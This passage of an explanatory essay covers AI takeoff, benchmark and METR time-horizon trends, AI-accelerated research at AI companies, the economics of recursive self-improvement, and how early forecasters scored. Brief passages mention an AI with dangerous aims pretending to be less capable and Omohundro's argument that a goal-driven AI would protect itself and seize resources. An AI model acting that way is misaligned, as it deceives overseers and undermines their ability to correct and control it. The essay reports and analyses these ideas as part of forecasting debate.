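| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Progress seems to more than triple in speed when measured in percentage points, from about 7 points a month to 24, but its speed barely changes on the logistic scale. The calculation is rough, because a score near zero depends on a few successes and because the games differ in difficulty. Steady progress on the logistic scale can still be very fast, since a model that improves by one unit a month goes from 5% to 95% in about six months.

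Some jumps in scores come from the software around a model. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The 99.9% is not directly comparable with March's 0.50%, which came from a different setup.

Yudkowsky made a related point against Christiano, which Astral Codex Ten illustrates with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports the rise from 5 to 15 as a small improvement, but the rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society. Historians could later draw a smooth curve through both years, but it would have been little help to people at the time.

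### The broader measures

Epoch AI's capability index avoids much of this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty. The top score was 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 167 in September 2026, with Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. The pace has stayed close to that since. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Progress seems to have sped up once, in 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived, and then continued at a steady rate. These figures don't measure how much AI itself contributed to the faster pace.

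Hanson would have expected such a curve. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that a system with many interacting parts improves more smoothly than any one part, and that the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. But the index is smooth partly because it averages many tests, and an average can hide a jump in one important skill. Its units are also arbitrary, and no score on it marks human level, so it measures the pace of progress but not how much remains.

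METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability in a more familiar unit. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is the logistic function again, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of t. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

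A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace someone for 12 hours, though people often read it that way. If b is 1, such a model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to three hours, and at least 95% of the time only on tasks of up to 38 minutes. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, which many jobs lack.

Since the spring of 2026, nobody has been able to measure the leading models' time horizons reliably. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks cannot support higher estimates. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are long enough. If a set contains only six tasks that take a person several days, one extra success raises the success rate on them by 17 percentage points and can change the estimated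 horizon substantially. New tasks are expensive because they require paying skilled people to spend days on each one. METR's series could therefore fail to show either a sudden jump or a slowdown in 2026.

### Effects on the economy

Hanson explained in IEEE Spectrum why machines could spread through the economy gradually and then suddenly. He pictured tasks as places in a landscape, with the most human tasks on the highest ground, and machines as a rising sea. While the water climbs a slope, each rise floods a few more tasks, and people often earn more from the tasks that remain. If the water reaches a wide plateau, a small rise floods a huge number of jobs at once. He expected this plateau near human level, especially if the machines were brain emulations, whose abilities would resemble people's on most tasks.

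So far progress seems to have been gradual. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

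In programming, some of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and releasing software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Lindsey Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. These figures would be consistent if coding made up 36% of the work behind a release. Doing that part 2.8 times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, would reduce the total time to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of what it was and raise output by 30%. Hanson had argued in 2008 that even a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex product usually improves the whole only a little.

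Two early writers expected AI to be in wide use before takeoff. In his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, Vinge listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the signs that it was approaching, and said that predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true. Hanson expected machines to take over tasks one after another for a long time before growth sped up. Both were right about wide use. Mass unemployment has not followed. However, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

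Experts also expect a long delay between machines being able to do all human work and being used for it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap comes from how the questions were worded, since employers would have an obvious reason to use machines that were better and cheaper at everything.

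Christiano made the gradual view testable by predicting that world output would double in four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has been growing at around 3%, so neither doubling has begun. Yudkowsky doubted that growth would give such a warning, because regulators can keep a useful but imperfect product off the market for years. He thought AI might destroy the world before most people could buy a self-driving car, and that an AI with dangerous aims could pretend to be less capable than it was. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's view even if a foom is close, and with Christiano's if takeoff is still some years away.

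## Are AI systems now improving themselves as foreseen?

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected any takeoff to depend on AI doing much of the work of improving AI. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of that work, but not in the way most early writers had imagined. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program that would read its own code and rewrite itself into a better version. In today's AI companies, many copies of one model write code and run experiments that help train a different model, while people decide what to try.

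### Why a model does not rewrite itself

A seed AI would have needed very little from outside. Each rewrite of its own code might take minutes, and the programmers would have little to do after starting it.

Rewriting its own code would not help a language model much, because most of its ability comes from weights that nobody knows how to improve by hand. The model probably has no better access to them than its makers do, since Claude could not even describe correctly how it adds two numbers. The dependable way to get better weights is training, so AI systems mostly help to produce a successor. The cycle has roughly six steps:

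1. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new way of filtering the training text will lower the model's error.
2. A researcher describes the task, and copies of the current model write the code. Other copies review and test it.
3. The copies start small training runs on the company's computers, watch for faults and restart the runs that fail.
4. They plot the results, and researchers decide which changes to try on larger models. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so this step needs a lot of computing power.
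5. The current model also produces training material. It writes practice problems and the programs that check the answers, and it grades work that no simple program can check.
6. The company trains the successor on a large cluster, tests it and gives it to its own staff, who use it for the next round.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of writing it themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a better model may enter the development cycle every month or two.

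AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a project takes ten days of coding and analysis and ten days of waiting for experiments. If an AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it would finish only twice as fast. Researchers can shorten the wait somewhat by running more experiments at once, if they have enough computers, or by choosing experiments better, if their judgement is good enough.

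AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by proposing changes and keeping the best, is probably the closest thing to a seed AI. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one component of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had improved the process that produces its own successors. But the speedup shortened the whole training run by only about 1% and did not make Gemini more intelligent.

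The present cycle has more in common with Hanson's UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to build better ones. Anthropic's staff build its next models with the help of models that customers cannot yet buy. Hanson doubted that such a company could pull far ahead, so the important question is how much the tools speed up the company's work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of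 Anthropic's models but no payment.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

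The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the later rise look too steep and the 1.9 estimate too high, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. Naam, whose argument comes later in this section, adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

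The result also depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

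METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the overall pace did. Compute would have supplied 59% of the earlier progress if it grew fivefold a year and efficiency grew threefold. If the overall pace then rose to 1.9 times its old value while compute still contributed 0.59, the other sources would have to contribute 1.31 instead of 0.41, or about 3.2 times as much. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, they would have to contribute about twice as much. This assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is only roughly true.

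METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that faster growth in spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. They and METR could both be partly right, because a company can hire more people and buy more computing power for experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

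### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the index scores but not the estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others speed up too. He promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

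Anthropic's earlier public statements are a reason to want evidence beyond its own claims. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same risk report, which gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Calling 1.97 "not yet 2" is accurate, but it gives readers a different impression from "roughly 2". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

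In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR has its own incentives. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures are reassuring, and METR is unlikely to be flattering Anthropic when it publicly complains about the company's redactions. Still, the public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any exact number.

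### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's employees give much larger estimates than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally.

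There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models have improved greatly since then, but people may still be bad at judging their effect on speed. In May 2026, METR also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

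Another difficulty is deciding what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test. AI has made a company four times as productive if the company would be just as happy with no AI but with every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point with its Mythos model.

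In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had in the years before AI wrote most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless argued that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

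Such a conclusion depends partly on coding's share of research work. Under a common economic formula, if that share is α and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^α. Output doubles if coding is a third of the work and grows 2.8 times if it is half. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if people now write programs they would not have bothered with before.

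| Measure | Times the earlier level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of index scores, all developers' models included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| Pace of index scores, before METR added newer models | 1.7 | Infobae |
| Pace of index scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | METR |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 | Anthropic |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 | The Indian Express |

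The numbers shrink as the measure gets closer to finished models, which fits Hanson's point about improving one part of a complex product.

Anthropic has also tested its models on narrower research tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, one test measures how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. All these figures come from Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, and no outsider had audited them.

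In September Anthropic added a measure of who is in charge of the work. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures could be inflated if those models rate Claude's work too highly.

The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

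### Long tests and short tasks

OpenAI also published figures on how often its agents succeed at real research tasks of different lengths, and extended them in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses them to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do without help. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's test tasks were much longer, at roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

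Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It records how long a generally skilled programmer takes, but a company specialist who already knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. The rest probably comes from METR's tests being tidier than real work.

If AI's reach on real tasks doubled every four months, as it does on tests, the 33-fold gap would delay automation by only about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that real reach is growing much more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's figures rose far less between June and October than either the METR trend or the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario implied. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, forecasts that extend the test results will be wrong by many years.

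METR's finding that AI speeds up research is consistent with agents reliably completing only short tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at an hour-long task 40% of the time, and a researcher can check each attempt in five minutes. The researcher will check 2.5 attempts on average to get a good result, which takes 12.5 minutes and saves most of an hour. The agent is useful even though its success rate is half the 80% Naam uses. But the saving disappears if checking takes as long as doing the work, or if every attempt fails for the same reason. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will soon replace researchers than against the claim that it helps them now.

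### What a runaway requires

Faster research is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because discoveries may also become harder to make. Economists describe this balance with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling needs more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

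time for the next doubling / time for this doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is greater than 1, each takes less time than the one before, and if r is less than 1, each takes more. Starting with a doubling that takes a year, three rounds go as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 50 months |
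| 1.3 | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months | 31 months |

If r is 0.7, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is 1.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under seven years, although physical limits would stop them. Solomonoff's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find.

The equation supports Yudkowsky's claim that steady progress needs exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, because r has to equal 1. But at r = 1.05, each doubling of efficiency takes only 3% less time than the last, so the change of pace would be modest even after a thousandfold gain. Progress could therefore look steady for years over a range of values of r.

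An r above 1 is not enough for a foom, because the starting speed matters as much as r. With r at 1.3 and a first doubling that takes a year, the doubling time falls below a week only after 25 doublings, when the software is over 30 million times as efficient. If the first doubling took a month, the entire series of doublings would fit into seven months. The starting speed could be high if a company can run tens of thousands of copies of its first fully automated researcher.

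Nobody knows r for AI well enough to say whether it is above or below 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of their tests. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden judged that r for AI software was probably between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2.

The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has grown. If total research effort triples each year and efficiency grows g-fold, r is log g / log 3. Ho and colleagues gave a range for g of 1.8 to 6.3 for language models, which puts r between 0.5 and 1.7. And r may fall later, since an algorithm cannot become more efficient forever.

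The equation also assumes that more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers. If every new idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers will spend their time waiting for processors. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Extra researchers could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed for leading models.

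METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in the conclusion. A doubled pace of progress also isn't enough to determine r, because a new tool that doubles the amount of research done will double the pace at first even if r is only 0.7. The sign of a runaway would be each improved model raising the pace again without a matching increase in hardware or staff.

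### Will it happen in 2027?

METR's findings changed some forecasts dramatically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

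They calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the pace it would otherwise have. That roughly agrees with METR's figures, since 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Under the scoring rule used for the early claims, that is more than 4.6 bits of surprise.

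Their new date comes from several methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on who leads its research gives late 2027. Employees' reports of their own productivity suggest mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, the median fell to February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from one company and some use the same METR estimate.

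Using METR's estimate for all developers instead would make the speedup from AI much smaller. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year. So an 80% share would be a shock if it applied to Anthropic's models alone, but would be close to an existing forecast if it applied to the whole field.

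Naam would also object that the group is extending trends on tests when data on real work are available. Lifland and colleagues can answer that METR measured the speed of progress itself, which already reflects every failed agent and wasted experiment. That answer is good for the present but less helpful for 2027, because replacing the last human researchers requires AI to do the work it now does worst, such as choosing problems and judging unclear results. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers were more cautious in a September 2026 paper, treating an intelligence explosion as possible but not certain.

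### How the early claims score

Good's premise that sufficiently capable machines could do the intellectual work of designing machines has held up so far. AI systems now write most of the code at one leading company and run many of its experiments. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine taking over the design work, but models that still make elementary mistakes already do part of it alongside people.

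The seed AI picture wrongly described how machines would begin to improve machines. Its proponents expected a small team with ordinary computers to build a program that rewrote itself. Instead, thousands of employees use enormous clusters to train separate successor models. A future AI might still learn to edit its own weights directly, or discover a method that makes large training runs unnecessary. Until then, each improvement requires a company to train another model, which gives people a chance to stop the process before the next training run.

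Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed is untested, because no such machine exists yet. His argument also did not establish that r would stay above 1. METR's evidence should make an explosion seem somewhat more likely than it did a year ago, because a weak feedback loop would have been hard to detect. But Anthropic's acceleration so far would look the same whether it was the first round of a runaway or a large, temporary boost from a new tool.

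## Which ways of reasoning gave the better forecasts?

The central claim, that machines will set off an intelligence explosion, is still untested. One way to judge how far to trust the people who made it is to check how well their methods worked on questions that have since been settled. Most of the early claims came from extending a hardware trend, arguing from human evolution, applying regularities from economics, or asking experts.

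### How the four methods did

Extending hardware trends gave good dates for computers as fast as the brain but bad dates for human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers an explanation by separating "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that reliably follows from enough work and money, and across thousands of engineers it averages out into a fairly steady trend. Insight depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so predicting it is like predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been unsolved since the nineteenth century. Faster hardware needed only grind, but forecasts of human-level AI also depended on any missing insights arriving on time.

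Yudkowsky's arguments from human evolution correctly suggested that capable AI would be general, but they also led him to expect that it would need little computing power. He noted that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that a small change in brain design seemed to separate people from chimpanzees. Both facts suggest that a fairly short program could grow into a mind. But Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, points out that ten million lines of code might be enough for human-level ability and computing power could still be the main obstacle. Language models fit that description because their code is short but training them takes an enormous amount of computing power.

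Hanson's economic regularities gave good forecasts of competition between AI projects and the spread of improvements, but he was wrong about what the systems would contain. His forecast of a sudden jump in economic growth is untested, and it extends a pattern with very few cases. Armstrong and colleagues test such patterns by imagining slightly different histories. If Europe had had little coal, for example, industry might have started much later, and Hanson's method would have given a different date for the next jump. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seems less dependent on accidents, because it is hard to imagine a thriving technological civilisation whose computers did not improve exponentially. The test shows how much a pattern depends on accidents, but a pattern that depends on them can still continue.

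Asking experts produced dates scattered over many decades. It also misled Hanson, who expected brain emulation to arrive before AI partly because older AI researchers thought AI was far away. Surveys at least recorded how unsure the experts were, which a single famous forecast often doesn't show.

### Five famous predictions

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves. Hardly anyone was better qualified to judge. Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, and Shannon had founded information theory. Their proposal was careful and divided the problem into sensible parts. But the IBM 701 had only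 73,728 bits of memory, and the problems took many decades. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the four men had solved so many complex problems with simple models that they expected a simple model to work for language too.

Ten years later, in 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that early successes would keep giving way to unexpected difficulties, and that computers would struggle with context and ambiguous sentences. He was right about both for a long time, and largely for the right reasons, while the people with the best credentials were wrong. But he was badly wrong to suggest that digital computers might be close to the limit of what they could do.

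In his "Chinese room" argument (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for handling Chinese symbols, so that he gave fluent replies without understanding any Chinese. The argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, but Armstrong and colleagues draw testable claims from the intuitions behind it. One is that programs such as SHRDLU did not understand "block" just because a programmer had used the word as a label, and that this approach to AI would fail. It did fail, and Yudkowsky's random-symbol test for Cyc uses a similar idea. Another is that a project using brain-like components should do better than one using ordinary computers. Armstrong and colleagues said in 2014 that it was too early to judge this claim. The evidence since then counts against it, because today's leading neural networks run on ordinary digital chips.

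Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that an AI built only to play chess well would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because this would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues accept that such an AI could behave this way, but say that further assumptions are needed to conclude that most AIs would. They also examine Kurzweil, whose extrapolations of computing trends were more reliable than his judgement of his own record.

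They conclude that explicit models generally beat unaided judgement. The assumptions in an explicit model are visible, so other people can find any that are wrong. Research on expert forecasting supports this conclusion, because experts are often better at building a simple model than at making the forecast themselves.

An explicit model can still be wrong. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" covers both biological evolution and technology, and Armstrong and colleagues could not find an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it. Dreyfus's model, a cycle of success, excitement and disappointment, worked well for decades, but anyone who used it in 2015 to predict that deep learning would soon stall was wrong. The Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's paper also show how hard it is to tell in advance which forecaster to believe.

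### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reviewed the 700-plus-page published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Using a single document made it harder to cherry-pick one man's mistakes. It also let 1a3orn judge each man against the other. 1a3orn included only questions on which strong evidence had arrived, and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by it.

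| Question | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky was right that it was not |
| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | Yudkowsky, but only slightly, because both men were very unsure |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson |
| Would computing power matter as much as algorithms? | Hanson |
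| Would AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Hard to call |
| Would AI come from a few insights and have a simple design? | Hard to call |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better. The result could range from a draw to a clear win for him, depending on how a reader weights the topics. 1a3orn thought that giving Cyc a lot of weight might produce a draw, but that computing power should count for more.

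Hanson leads three to two on the questions with clear verdicts. If the better forecaster wins each question 70% of the time, each win multiplies a forecaster's odds of being the better one by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and each loss divides them by the same amount. Hanson's lead of one therefore raises the chance that he is the better forecaster from 50% to 70%. Reaching 95% takes a lead of four, which would usually require about ten independent questions.

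Even counting five separate questions is generous, because the two about sharing both depend largely on whether AI designs converge. Hanson won both because the designs did converge. If the two count as one question, the score is tied at two each.

1a3orn also concluded that people can adjust a theory until it fits the past and are bad at noticing when they do. Hanson therefore preferred tools that had already made successful forecasts. The expectations about computing power that Yudkowsky drew from brains and evolution mostly failed, while those Hanson drew from how other industries had standardised mostly succeeded.

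This is sensible advice, but the debate is weak evidence for it. 1a3orn drew the lesson after seeing which forecasts had succeeded, so it is itself an explanation fitted to the past. Hanson also admired Cyc despite his interest in economic history. Tools that have worked before may fail for an unprecedented event, and Hanson allowed for this when he gave a sizeable chance that his own historical pattern would not hold.

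### What readers objected to

Readers disputed individual verdicts in both directions. One reader would have sided with Yudkowsky on the question about shared learning, because companies mostly train new models from scratch, and with Hanson on the question about human knowledge, because the most useful systems learn so much by imitating people.

Another reader challenged the verdict on computing power by imagining that researchers in 2008 had received either modern chips or modern papers. The reader thought the chips might eventually have led them to invent the transformer, but that the papers would have taken them a long way on the hardware they already had. The small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against the claim about the papers, because the efficiency gains they found were much smaller when little computing power was used.

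Some readers made a more basic objection, that 1a3orn had misread the two men. One argued that Hanson's model implied deep learning could not work at all, because Hanson thought each skill would need its own engineering. Another suspected that 1a3orn had misunderstood Yudkowsky's point about sharing improvements. Yudkowsky had been describing an AI that changes its own code, whereas 1a3orn's evidence was about people who improve a design and publish it.

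If Hanson did not allow for one general network, and Yudkowsky dismissed large, simple networks, then both models failed on the most important development of the period. Hanson's narrow win does not show that his model of AI was good, because a comparison only measures which forecast did better. For example, if one man had given deep learning's success a 5% chance and the other had given it 2%, the first would win by 1.3 bits, even though the outcome surprised him by 4.3 bits and his rival by 5.6.

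One reader compared the debate to astrology because people still disagree about what the predictions meant, even after the evidence has come in. After struggling to extract clear predictions, 1a3orn advises people to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without naming specific forecasts.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, replied that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples and openly called them cherry-picked:

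- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- Soon afterwards he expected his own small team to build transhuman AI, probably by about 2010.
- In 2008 he was confident that AI would advance suddenly, in one place and with little computing power.
- He treated the arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive while they still had large gaps.
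- He relied on "coherence arguments", which say that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited and so a capable AI will tend to act as if it had one consistent goal. Critics reply that almost any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal.
- He did not seem to have taken this record into account.

Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his early work, and one compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people as young as Yudkowsky was then decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and start an organisation to deal with it. His disavowal also doesn't cover the AI forecast he posted in January 2002. Still, these early forecasts come from the same few years and much the same outlook, so they are closer to one mistake than to two separate ones.

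Critics also said that someone could write a similar list about any prominent thinker. The choice of examples matters. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But Garfinkel's own footnote quotes Yudkowsky as saying the figure "doesn't sound right" except near the end of the process, after some years of development. Garfinkel later said he had used the first examples that came to mind, and conceded that his post did not properly support its main conclusion. He still thinks the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

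Another reply was that old forecasts are weak evidence about present arguments, which people can read and judge for themselves. Yudkowsky's defenders still accept many of the arguments that Garfinkel criticised, including the case for a sudden takeoff, so they saw no reason for him to retract them. Garfinkel agreed that people should read the arguments, but newcomers often cannot weigh them and rely partly on reputation.

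Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong quality. He argued that people who break new ground inevitably have mixed track records, and that cautious people look accurate partly because they make few big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said the main reason to listen to him is to learn which ideas to take seriously.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions. Suppose a donor wants to prevent human extinction from a pandemic. The work helps only if AI does not kill everyone anyway, so a donor who puts the risk from AI at 50% should halve their estimate of the work's value. A donor who puts it at 95% should divide the estimate by 20, and one who puts it at 99.99% should divide it by 10,000.

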